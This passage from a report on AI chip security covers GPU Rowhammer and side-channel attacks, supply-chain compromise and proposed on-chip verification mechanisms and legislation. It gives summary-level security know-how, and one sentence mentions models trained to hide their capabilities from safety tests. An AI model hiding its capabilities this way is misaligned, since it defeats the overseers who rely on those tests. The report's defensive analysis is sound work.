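| *GPUThor* | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 72,000 to 377,000 | Control of the server, error correction on | Advised several defences together |

Every card in the table uses GDDR6.

Nvidia published new guidance on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. OSG, the research network, told its members that Nvidia still recommends error correction, but no longer as a complete defence. Operators should also turn on the IOMMU, watch for memory errors and review who shares their cards. A driver update alone does not solve the problem. Nvidia suggests data-centre products where security matters most.

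According to Nvidia's guidance, a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover of the server. This may be too optimistic. *GPUThor* reports a successful takeover with the IOMMU on, using a triple flip and building on the driver weakness from *GPUBreach*. That weakness is in software, so Nvidia can fix it by making the driver check whatever it receives from the card.

### High-bandwidth memory

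None of the five studies reports a flipped bit in HBM, the memory in the accelerators that train frontier models. *GPUHammer* found no flips on an A100, which has HBM2e, and *GPUThor* found none on an A30, which has HBM2. Both cards belong to the Ampere generation of 2020 and 2021, and neither paper reports a test on an H100 or a Blackwell accelerator.

These results may arise because HBM withstands more accesses, contains a different defence against Rowhammer, or has flips that its own error correction hides. *GPUHammer* notes that the A100, H100 and newer accelerators correct errors inside the memory chips, and TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* adds that the Hopper and Blackwell cards with this feature turn it on automatically. *GPU Memory Exploits*, a website by the *GDDRHammer* and *GeForge* teams, warns that future attacks causing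 several flips at once might get past this correction.

HBM is also vulnerable in principle. *GPUHammer* cites laboratory tests in which bits in HBM2 chips on special test boards flipped after around 20,000 accesses, compared with a minimum of about 12,300 for the GDDR6 in its own experiment. But a test board gives researchers direct control of the memory, which an attacker who rents an accelerator does not have.

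Data-centre accelerators also limit the damage from a detected error. NVIDIA says an uncorrectable error on an A100 or H100 need not crash every program on the chip, whereas on earlier generations it did. This would help against attacks meant to crash the machine, but not against triple bit flips that the hardware does not detect.

According to *GPUBreach*, Nvidia's 2025 notice listed Hopper and Blackwell among the generations that Rowhammer might affect. Vendors have good reason to word such notices broadly, so the list is weak evidence of a practical attack. For now, Rowhammer is a proven danger to clouds that rent out certain workstation cards, but it has not been shown to threaten the clusters that train frontier models. However, attacks went from eight bit flips to hundreds of thousands per gigabyte in about a year, and operators keep their accelerators for much longer than that.

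### Leaks between customers who share hardware

A side channel can leak information even when the memory has no fault. Two programs that share a cache (a small, fast store of recently used data) or a link between chips slow each other down slightly, so one program can time its own work to infer something about what the other is doing.

In *Leaky DNN* (2020), Wei and colleagues showed that when two users take turns on one Nvidia GPU, one can recover details of the structure of the other's neural network. *Spy in the GPU Box* (2023), by Dutta and colleagues, showed that spying is also possible between separate GPUs. On an Nvidia server whose GPUs were joined by fast NVLink connections, a program on one GPU could identify the application running on another and learn some design settings of a machine-learning model.

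Zhang and colleagues found in *NVBleed* (2025) that traffic on the NVLink connection revealed which of 18 scientific and AI applications another user was running. Some information also leaked between separate virtual machines in Google's cloud, which customers would expect the hypervisor to keep apart. In *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* (2026), Jin, Guo and Zhang studied virtual machines that share a single GPU, using the GPU's store of recent memory-address lookups as the channel. They point out that researchers have rarely looked for leaks of this kind, even though cloud companies widely use shared GPUs.

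Gu and colleagues studied the H100's confidential computing mode and found that encrypted traffic between the main processor and the accelerator could still reveal information through details of the messages that coordinate their work.

The attacks in these studies revealed much less than a Rowhammer takeover does. Learning that a competitor is training a model of a certain shape may be useful, but it is far from having the weights. The attacker also has to run a program at the same time as the victim, on the same GPU or one linked to it. Frontier developers that rent whole racks rarely share hardware in this way. Smaller developers that rent part of a server are more exposed, and they would face a similar risk with any vendor's chips if the provider divided them in the same way.

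### LeftoverLocals

In *LeftoverLocals* (2024), Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf described a simpler leak. Each core of a GPU has a small working memory for the program it is running. Some GPUs did not clear this memory when a program finished, so the next program could read what was left. On an AMD card, the researchers recovered enough data to reconstruct a language model's answers to another user.

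The flaw affected GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, a British chip designer, but Sorensen and Khlaaf did not find it on the Nvidia devices they tested. This complicates a simple argument against depending on Nvidia, because a developer that had moved from Nvidia to AMD to reduce its risk would have acquired the flaw. Nvidia may have done better because researchers had already spent years looking for leftover data on its GPUs, which would support the view that a dominant product benefits from closer scrutiny.

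The case also supports diversity, because if the field had used both AMD and Nvidia chips, only some users would have been exposed. But four companies with separate designs made the same mistake, and they did not get it from a common supplier. They all seem to have assumed that nobody needed to clear this memory between programs. The ten-developer calculation, in which two vendors had a tenth of their risk in common, has to allow for shared components and also for shared habits like this one, which a list of suppliers will not reveal.

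Leftover data has a straightforward remedy, unlike memory cells that flip too easily. Software can clear the memory after each program runs, with a small loss of speed, but every affected company has to release its own fix.

### Vendor, memory maker or operator

A buyer can avoid a weakness by changing vendor only if the weakness belongs to that vendor.

| Weakness | What it mainly follows | Would changing vendor help? |
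|---|---|---|
| Driver that trusts data from a compromised card | Nvidia | Yes |
| Uncorrectable error that stops the whole card | Nvidia's older and workstation designs | Yes, but so would a newer Nvidia accelerator |
| Bits that flip under Rowhammer | The memory's maker, type and generation | Only if the new chip uses different memory |
| Error correction or IOMMU switched off | The operator | No |
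| Timing leaks between users | Sharing a chip or a link | Rarely |
| Data left in a GPU's working memory | Each vendor's design | Yes or no, depending on the vendor |

The evidence that a graphics card's vulnerability to Rowhammer depends on its memory is good but incomplete. *GPUThor* found no bit flips on the A10, a data-centre card with the same GA102 processor and type of memory as the vulnerable A6000, so Nvidia's processor design cannot be the whole explanation. The brand of memory cannot be either, because all 25 cards in Hu and colleagues' study had Samsung memory, including the eight on which they found no flips. Nobody has published a comparison of graphics cards that differ only in who made the memory.

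Rival accelerators often use HBM from the same three makers. If researchers found a way to flip bits in one maker's HBM, the weakness could affect Google's or AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's, but not Nvidia accelerators that use another maker's memory. An attacker would still have to adapt the method to each vendor's processor, because processors differ in how they arrange data in memory and how quickly they can access it.

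Rowhammer is also badly suited to harming many developers at once. Even among the 16 vulnerable A6000s, the number of bit flips ranged from 233 to 4,051 per gigabyte, and the weak cells are in different places on each card. The *GPUThor* attack took four days of preparation on a single A6000. An attacker would have to find a way to run programs on each developer's machines and then repeat that preparation there.

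## Supply-chain compromise and reliance on one company

In a supply-chain compromise, an attacker alters a product before delivery, and customers install the alteration themselves. The attacker therefore doesn't need to find a way into each victim's machines, as an outsider exploiting a flaw in a finished product would. A vendor can do similar damage by accident if it sends out an update with a serious mistake.

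An accelerator passes through many hands before it starts work, and the evidence of tampering is much stronger at some stages than at others.

| Stage | What could go wrong | Best public evidence from any industry | Known cases involving Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Someone adds a hidden function to the plans | Documented | None |
| Fabrication | The factory changes the circuits | Shown on researchers' test chips | None |
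| Assembly | Someone adds or swaps a part on the board | Alleged and denied | None |
| Shipping | Someone opens the crate and alters the machine | Documented | None |
| Signing | Someone steals or misuses the vendor's keys | Documented | Theft of two old Windows certificates |
| Updates | The vendor sends out malicious or faulty code | Documented several times | No malicious release |

The clearest case of design tampering involved Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. In 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged its machines so the agencies could read customers' messages. The machines were far simpler than AI chips, but the case shows that an intelligence service can control a popular vendor for decades without its customers finding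 out.

The evidence of tampering during assembly is much weaker. Bloomberg Businessweek alleged in 2018 that Chinese agents had hidden tiny spy chips on server boards made for the American company Supermicro. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story, and nobody has since publicly shown an altered board.

An NSA document that the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014 describes how the agency intercepted servers and routers on their way to customers, installed surveillance devices in them and sent them on. AI servers also change hands several times. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports Huang's testimony that chips go astray after computer manufacturers have built them into systems for data centres and cloud providers. Nvidia has trouble tracking its chips at that point, so a buyer may also struggle to confirm that nobody opened a server in transit. Attestation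 would reveal altered firmware on the accelerator, but probably not an extra part elsewhere on the board.

### Malicious changes to a chip's circuits

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. It usually has a trigger, which responds to a rare event, and a payload, which does the damage. Ordinary factory tests check whether a chip does what it should, so they are unlikely to set off the trigger. If only one particular 64-bit number set it off, a tester who tried a billion numbers every second would need about 585 years to try them all.

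Researchers have built Trojans that are very hard to detect. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker and colleagues, 2013) describes one that adds no components and only changes the chemical treatment of existing transistors. It could weaken a random-number generator without making it fail its tests. A year later, another team showed that an electron microscope could reveal such changes. In *A2* (2016), Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan made a working processor with a tiny Trojan that gave an ordinary program full control. None of the standard programs they ran triggered the Trojan.

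The best test of detecting changes on real chips is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner and colleagues, 2023). One group made 40 small changes to the design files of four chips. A second group photographed the manufactured chips under an electron microscope and compared the images with those files. It found 37 of the differences and missed three, all on the chip with the smallest features (28 nanometres). The comparison also produced about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, the small standard circuits that make up a chip.

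This result is encouraging, but it would be difficult to repeat on an accelerator. Nvidia's current chips have features much smaller than 28 nanometres. At the study's rate of about one false alarm per 3,000 cells, a chip with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000 false alarms. The method also destroys the chip, so an inspector can only check samples. The inspector also needs the original design files, which Nvidia keeps secret. If the Trojan were already in those files, the inspection would miss it because the chip would match them.

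Factories print every chip of a given design from the same set of patterns, called masks. A malicious change to a mask would appear in every chip made from it, so a good inspection of a single chip would be enough to find it. An attacker could avoid this by using a second set of masks to alter only a few chips, but this would be very expensive. If one chip in a thousand were altered, an inspector would have to destroy and examine about 3,000 chips to have a 95 per cent chance of including an altered one.

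A factory Trojan could therefore affect nearly every accelerator in a generation, and no patch could remove it. But it is one of the least likely attacks in the table. The attacker would need people inside TSMC or its mask suppliers, would have to wait months for the chips to reach customers, and could not correct a mistake. Stealing a signing key or bribing a software engineer would be cheaper and faster.

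### What Lapsus$ took from Nvidia

In February 2022, a group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's corporate network. Nvidia said in a statement quoted by the security company Deepwatch that the intruder had taken employee credentials and some proprietary information and had begun leaking it online. The group published a 20-gigabyte archive that it said contained source code from Nvidia's GPU driver and secret material on Falcon, a family of small control processors inside Nvidia's chips. Windows Central's *Leaked NVIDIA data is being used to bypass Windows security and attack PCs* reports that the group wanted Nvidia to remove a restriction on cryptocurrency mining from its gaming cards.

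The thieves obtained login details for about 71,300 accounts, according to figures Arghire cites in SecurityWeek, and later cracked many of the passwords. Nvidia had fewer than 25,000 employees at the time, so many of the accounts probably belonged to former employees.

The theft also included two certificates that Nvidia had used to sign Windows software. Both had expired, but Windows still accepted them for drivers. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* explains that Windows required a trusted timestamp, which shows when a company signed a file, only for certificates issued after 29 July 2015. Within days, criminals were signing malware with Nvidia's certificates. TechTarget's *Hackers using stolen Nvidia certificates to sign malware* reports that several researchers collected samples, and Windows Central lists backdoors and password-stealing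 tools among them.

There is no public evidence that Lapsus$ changed any Nvidia product or obtained the keys that sign accelerator firmware. The stolen certificates helped attackers on Windows computers, but most AI clusters run Linux and do not rely on those certificates. The source code leak may have done more lasting harm, because anyone could search the code for flaws.

A stolen firmware key would be harder to handle than a stolen certificate. Microsoft can make Windows reject a certificate, but a chip checks firmware against a public key its maker fixed in the hardware. In 2023 extortionists who had broken into the computer maker MSI published some of its private keys. The security company Binarly found that they included keys for a startup check built into Intel's chips, and the owners of affected machines had no simple way to replace the matching public keys. Some newer designs let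 a chip retire a leaked key and accept a spare, but the chip must receive that instruction before an attacker reaches it.

### A poisoned update and a faulty one

The standard example of a poisoned update is the attack on SolarWinds, whose Orion software helps companies and governments manage their networks. Attackers broke into the company's build system, which turns source code into finished software, and inserted a backdoor while it was building Orion. SolarWinds then signed the result as usual, and customers began installing it in March 2020. FireEye, a security company that was itself a victim, exposed the attack that December. The US government later identified the attackers as Russia's foreign intelligence service.

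SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed the compromised versions. The White House later counted about 100 companies and nine federal agencies that the attackers went on to exploit, roughly 0.6 per cent of 18,000. The attackers could have entered thousands of organisations but exploited only those that interested them most, which also helped them stay hidden.

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate, with no attacker involved. CrowdStrike's software runs in the most privileged part of Windows and frequently receives small files describing new threats. One of these files made the software look for a twenty-first value where there were only twenty, which crashed the computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines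 by hand. Although fewer than 1 per cent of the world's Windows machines crashed, airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations because the affected machines were used for important work.

Many CrowdStrike customers had chosen to run a slightly older version of the program so that others would find any problems first. This did not help because the setting did not cover the small files, which went to everyone at once. CrowdStrike has since started releasing these files in stages and letting customers decide when to accept them.

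### What would be different with accelerators

A faulty driver or firmware release is unlikely to stop the world's AI clusters all at once, because operators choose when to install it. An operator with 10,000 accelerators can try a new release on 100 of them for a week. If the release crashes them, the operator loses 1 per cent of its capacity for a few days, and other customers hear about the problem before they install it.

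Some of what Nvidia supplies can reach customers' systems outside scheduled maintenance. A developer's systems may automatically fetch the latest version of an Nvidia container image, and customers who use confidential computing check Nvidia's lists of approved firmware and revoked certificates. If Nvidia published a wrong list, verification programs around the world could reject genuine chips and withhold the keys to protected models. New jobs would then fail to start, though those already running might continue. Such an error is probably the closest equivalent to CrowdStrike's mistake, although nobody has reported such an incident.

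Testing in stages works much less well against an attacker. The backdoor in SolarWinds' Orion software stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation, so it would have passed a one-week trial. An operator would have had to hold back the compromised release for about nine months to learn that it was malicious, and delaying every driver update that long leaves known flaws open to much less skilled attackers.

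A valid signature does not protect against this kind of trust attack, but good network isolation can help. The SolarWinds backdoor had to contact its controllers over the internet for instructions, which an accelerator in a closed cluster usually cannot do. Malicious code in the driver could still damage a training run without instructions, or wait until a particular date to act.

Recovery might also be slower than it was for CrowdStrike's customers, who mostly had to delete one file. Firmware that stops a chip from starting can stop it from accepting a repair, so many server components have a spare copy of their firmware. If the spare fails, the operator needs new hardware, and the shortage of memory and packaging would make it hard to replace many thousands of accelerators quickly.

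### The company as something others depend on

An attacker may not need to break into a vendor if an employee will help. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), by a US panel of officials and industry experts, describes how Lapsus$ advertised for insiders and offered up to $20,000 a week for access to telephone companies. Chip designers face the same danger. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing more than 500 confidential files, some about the company's TPUs. But no insider is publicly known to have planted malicious code in an accelerator.

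Requiring two people to approve each release greatly reduces the risk that corrupt employees will release malicious firmware. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 employees can each approve firmware alone, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming corrupt in a given year. The chance that at least one becomes corrupt that year is about 9.5 per cent. If each release needs two approvals, an attack requires at least two corrupt employees, and the chance of that is about 0.5 per cent. The real benefit would be smaller, because an intelligence service that had recruited one employee would look for a second. A vendor can reduce the risk further by letting fewer people approve releases.

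A court or government could also order a vendor to misuse its own keys. In 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write and sign software that would weaken the passcode protection on a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, arguing that the software would endanger its other customers, and the government dropped the case when it found another way into the phone. The courts never settled whether they could compel a company to sign such code.

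Nvidia could receive a similar order. No such order is publicly known, though a secret one would leave little trace, and Chinese officials have voiced suspicions about hidden controls in Nvidia's chips. A government could also order Nvidia to withhold updates. After the United States restricted trade with Huawei in 2019, Google could no longer supply its apps for new Huawei phones, and it needed a temporary licence to keep updating the old ones. If a government stopped Nvidia from sending patches or certificate information to a country, the chips there would keep running, but with a growing number of known flaws.

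Events in November 2026 showed how closely the US government is involved with Nvidia. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive after reports of extramarital affairs, including one with a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer. US officials suspect the former executive of ties to Chinese intelligence. The board's chair had said it did not intend to bring Huang back, but it reinstated him days later, on 23 November (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). President Trump had publicly called for the move the day before (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*).

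On 8 November, Nvidia's board said it had no reason to believe that national security or the company's secrets had been compromised. When it reinstated Huang, it cited advice from senior US officials and said it was confident that his return posed no national security risk. Its independent investigation continues. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang apologised to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December and does not believe that the former executive is a Chinese asset.

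Senators were mainly concerned with smuggling. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Huang acknowledged publicly for the first time that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips into China. Huang maintained that Nvidia had followed the export rules, and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. A Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

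No public evidence connects any of this to the security of Nvidia's products. The reporting by NPR, PBS News and Newsweek is about exports, Huang's conduct and possible contact with Chinese intelligence, not altered chips, malicious firmware or stolen signing keys. In response, Nvidia has set up a board committee that it says will oversee national security policies, export controls and trade risk. Customers who worry about tampering would learn more from an outside review of how the company builds and signs its firmware.

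### Whether a large vendor is safer

A large vendor can spread the cost of security over more sales. A $500 million security programme would have taken less than 0.5% of Nvidia's AI revenue for nine months of 2025, but it would take half the revenue of a company with $1 billion in sales. The money could pay for guarded signing systems, teams that independently build each release and compare the results, and specialists who hunt for intruders.

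The attacks by Lapsus$ show that a large budget is not enough to keep attackers out. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the group, which included teenagers, repeatedly got into some of the best-resourced companies in the world without using any previously unknown flaws. Duo, a company that sells login security, names Microsoft and Nvidia among the victims. The board also found that organisations with mature, layered defences held up best, especially if they used strong login checks and noticed suspicious account activity quickly. A medium-sized company can afford most of these measures.

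The argument for one large vendor is also weaker when the alternatives are large companies too. A developer that leaves Nvidia will mostly choose chips from Google, Amazon or AMD, all of which can pay for excellent security. The argument is much stronger when the alternative is a start-up with a few hundred employees, because its chips might be easier to tamper with, even if fewer people wanted to try.

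Spending does little about legal orders, since even a rich company must obey a valid one. A rich company can afford better lawyers, as Apple could in 2016, but a government also has more reason to issue it an order, because its signature would reach so many machines. One technical remedy is to require both the vendor and the operator to sign firmware, which Caliptra, the open root of trust, supports. The operator could not easily spot a well-hidden backdoor in the vendor's code, but a stolen key or a secret order to the vendor would no longer be enough to load new firmware onto the operator's chips.

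## Rules built into chips, and why one vendor makes them easier to introduce

A single vendor can build the same safeguard into millions of accelerators, though a flaw could spread just as widely. Governments want to know where advanced AI chips are and how their owners use them. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature in or beside a chip that helps check these facts or enforce rules about them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes the main proposals, drawing on a workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy.

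| Mechanism | What it would prove | What it needs | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check by signal delay | That a particular chip is within a certain distance of a known server | A secret key in the chip, servers in known places, and software to connect them | Nvidia offers software that does a version of this |
| Signed workload report | How much work a chip did, and perhaps what kind | A meter that the owner cannot alter, and a reliable record of which chips worked together | Research stage |
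| Usage limit or renewable licence | That a chip cannot run beyond a permitted size, amount or date | A lock in the chip, a counter or clock that the owner cannot reset, and somebody to issue licences | Proposed; no accelerator on sale is publicly known to need a government licence |
| flexHEG | Whatever its software can check, from location to the total computing power used in training | A second processor, and a sealed enclosure around it and the accelerator | Design studies |

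### Measuring distance with a signal

A location check starts like attestation, with a server sending the chip a random number to sign and return. The server, which is in a known place, also records how long the reply takes. The delay limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light.

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. It is usually much closer, because cables bend and network equipment causes delays. Every millisecond the chip spends computing its signature adds 100 km to the radius. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious regulator would assume a radius of 1,500 km.

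How well a chip's reply time can show its location depends on geography. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province to Singapore, is almost 2,000 km away, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore shows that the chip is not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. The same reply to a server in Seoul would show very little about where the chip is, because Beijing is only about 950 km from Seoul. The nearest part of the Chinese mainland is less than 400 km from Seoul, so the reply would have to arrive in under 4 milliseconds to show that the chip is not on the mainland.

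A slow connection can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so a smuggler cannot pass the test by adding delays, though an honest owner with a poor network may fail it. The smuggler would have to copy the chip's secret key to fake a nearby location, and chip designers try to make that impossible. O'Gara and colleagues list resistance to physical tampering by well-funded attackers, including states, among the unsolved problems.

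Chips that do not reply are harder to interpret. As an invented example, suppose that a regulator tracks a million exported chips and 25,000 of them do not reply. Of these, 20,000 are in storage, under repair or on closed networks, and smugglers have taken the other 5,000 and disconnected them. The regulator still needs inspectors to find the smuggled chips, but they have 25,000 chips to check instead of a million.

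A location check also cannot show who is using the chip, since a Chinese company can rent accelerators in Malaysia over the internet. The United States addresses this with a separate rule, in force since 19 November 2026. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that overseas data centres need a US licence to supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to firms headquartered in China. By the usual US formula, an H100 counts for about 15,800 points, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s.

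### Reporting what a chip has done

Nvidia's chips today sign attestation reports that describe their firmware and settings but not the computations they run. O'Gara and colleagues propose reports on how much computing power a developer used for a model, and possibly on the data and training methods. An auditor could then check a developer's statement without seeing the model's weights.

Such a report might support a rule like the one in a 2023 US executive order, which required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, 30,000 H100s would take about 97 days to reach the threshold.

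No single chip's meter would show that a developer had crossed the threshold. If the developer reported the work of only 20,000 of its 30,000 chips, the total would come to two thirds of the threshold. The auditor therefore also needs proof of which chips worked together. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the links between accelerators, so that each chip can exchange data only with others that have identified themselves. This would also make the weights harder to steal during training.

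Even a complete and accurate report covers only the chips that can produce one, so it would miss any work a developer did on another vendor's accelerators. A count of operations also doesn't show what the model can do or how its owner intends to use it.

### Limits and licences

Encrypted links could also enforce a limit on how many accelerators work together. If a rule limited clusters to 1,000 H100s, a developer would need about eight years to perform 10²⁶ operations on a single cluster. The limit would work because training normally requires very fast connections between chips. It would weaken if engineers learned to train well across many small clusters with slow connections.

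A licence gives more direct control. The regulator, or the vendor on its behalf, signs a short file that names a chip and states how long or how much it may run. The chip checks the signature and stops or slows down when the permission runs out. O'Gara and colleagues call this offline licensing because the chip can check the file without contacting anyone. If licences last 90 days and thieves steal chips at random times, a stolen chip works for another 45 days on average.

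Shorter licences would make theft less attractive, but they would also make honest owners more dependent on the office that issues them. If expiry dates were spread evenly over 90 days, a three-day outage at that office would stop about 3 per cent of chips. If every licence expired on the same day during the outage, all of the chips would stop. A valid licence also does not show whether its holder is using the chip for something dangerous.

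### A second processor beside the accelerator

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general system, called flexHEG. Each accelerator and its memory would be sealed in an enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions going to or from the accelerator would pass through this processor, which could inspect, encrypt and sign them. The system's flexibility comes from software, so a government that wanted a new kind of check could ask for an update instead of waiting for a new chip.

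The guarantee processors in a cluster would combine their records and sign a summary stating, for instance, that a model took less than a certain amount of computing power to train. The summary would not reveal the exact amount or how the developer trained the model. Petrie and colleagues see this as a substitute for a neutral inspector that rival states would all trust, since no such inspector exists.

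If somebody tried to open the enclosure, a sensor would make the device erase its secret keys. The sensor could also permanently disable the accelerator by burning out microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues would keep this sensor separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

An accelerator's owner could use FlexHEG only to prove claims to others, or FlexHEG could enforce a set of rules by blocking work that breaks them. The owner could have the power to change those rules, or a group of states could change them if a minimum number agreed. The device could also require a firmware update every three months, for example, and stop the accelerator if none arrived.

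Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to have weaker security and simpler rules. They also acknowledge that some checks depend on unsolved research. For example, a guarantee processor could confirm that a developer ran a safety test, but nobody yet knows how to make such tests reliable when the developer has trained the model to hide what it can do.

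### What a dominant vendor makes easier

When one company designs most accelerators, engineers have fewer designs to change. A mechanism in all of Nvidia's chips would cover about 65 per cent of computing power at recent market shares, and adding Google's would bring that to about 83 per cent. O'Gara and colleagues add that the rest of the supply chain is also concentrated, mostly in countries allied with the United States. They cite an estimate that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule for these chips would leave nearly all other electronics unaffected.

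The missing third matters less for export controls than for rules about training runs. Export controls apply to chips that leave the country, and Google has kept most of its TPUs in its own data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites two sources who say that Google's parent company, Alphabet, already tracks the location of its TPUs in a similar way. A rule about training runs would have to include TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips from the start, because Google DeepMind and Anthropic rely on them. Otherwise it would cover almost all training at OpenAI and xAI but miss most of it at Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

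A government also has fewer companies to persuade. In a market with twenty similar vendors, one that refused to add a location check could win customers from those that agreed. Buyers who dislike Nvidia's terms have few alternatives while accelerators are scarce. Faisal relays a report by The Information that Nvidia now asks neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that buy and rent out its chips) for customer lists before allocating them any accelerators. Nvidia can also reportedly take chips back if a data centre is late. The company has not published these terms and declined to comment. If the report is correct, Nvidia can impose within weeks conditions that a government might need years to turn into law.

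But a single powerful company can also block a rule. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia lobbied in 2025, with White House support, to remove an earlier export measure, the Gain AI Act, from the annual defence bill. Senator Jim Banks told Jensen Huang at the December 2026 hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill. Twenty small vendors would have found it harder to organise such a campaign. Concentration therefore makes a rule easier to introduce when the dominant vendor accepts it, but may have the opposite effect when the vendor does not.

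Inspectors benefit if most chips sign their reports in the same format, because they can use one verification program and need experts on only one design. This advantage is limited, since five vendors supply nearly all AI computing power and inspectors would need at most about five programs. Governments also don't need a single vendor to get a common format, because the vendors could agree on one, as several have already done for their root of trust with Caliptra.

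### Chips already in use

Sales are growing so fast that new chips soon account for more computing power than old ones. Suppose that the computing power sold each quarter keeps doubling every nine months, that Nvidia keeps its share of the market, and that every chip sold after a certain date contains the mechanism. If nobody retires older chips, half of all the computing power ever sold would come from chips sold after that date within nine months of it. The table shows how much of the total the mechanism would then cover.

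| Time since the start | If every vendor adopts it | If only Nvidia adopts it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 50% | about 33% |
| 18 months | 75% | about 49% |
| 36 months | about 94% | about 61% |

Real coverage would grow more slowly, because vendors keep selling an old generation for some time after introducing a new one. Coverage by Nvidia alone could also never exceed its market share.

A rule that covers a high percentage of chips can still leave out enough to be dangerous. The 30,000 H100s in the earlier example are less than 1 per cent of the Hopper accelerators that Nvidia has shipped outside China. Somebody who wanted to avoid a new rule could buy older chips second-hand and train a large model on them. These chips become less of a worry as they wear out and as the most capable models need more computing power than they can supply. But they will remain a problem for longer if developers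 find ways to train dangerous models with less computing power.

Location checks can work on many chips already in use, because they mainly need software and a key that recent Nvidia accelerators already contain. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* quotes Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, as saying in 2025 that much of the technology was already built into Nvidia's chips, and independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed. But the owner has to install the software, which a smuggler would not do voluntarily. A sealed enclosure like the one in flexHEG would require new hardware.

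Checks built into American chips would not cover Chinese ones, so they would reveal less about Chinese AI development as Chinese chips replace Nvidia's in China. Strict rules could speed up this shift by giving buyers another reason to choose Huawei. An agreement between the United States and China would need similar mechanisms in Chinese accelerators. Concentration might help there too, because Huawei is China's leading supplier and the Chinese government has a great deal of influence over it.

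China also has chips that no rule about Nvidia's products could cover. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* mentions allegations that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. If the allegations are true, smugglers evaded controls on a manufacturer even more dominant than Nvidia.

### The Chip Security Act

The main US proposal for location checks is the Chip Security Act. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it in the Senate in May 2025, and Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reports that a bipartisan group of eight members introduced it in the House on 15 May. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the original Senate version would have required that within 180 days exported chips have a way to verify their location, and that exporters report any chip that somebody had diverted or tampered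 with.

The bill advanced as evidence of smuggling grew. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item republished by Senator Jim Banks' office, reported that senators planned to add the bill and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill.

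The defence bill is a good way to pass the three measures because Congress has passed such a bill every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time on 3 December 2026. Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one needed before the measures could be added to the package. They were not yet law on 4 December.

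The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the draft allows this to be done through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips themselves. If the department chose inspections and company statements, chipmakers would not have to change their chips, and the number of vendors would matter much less.

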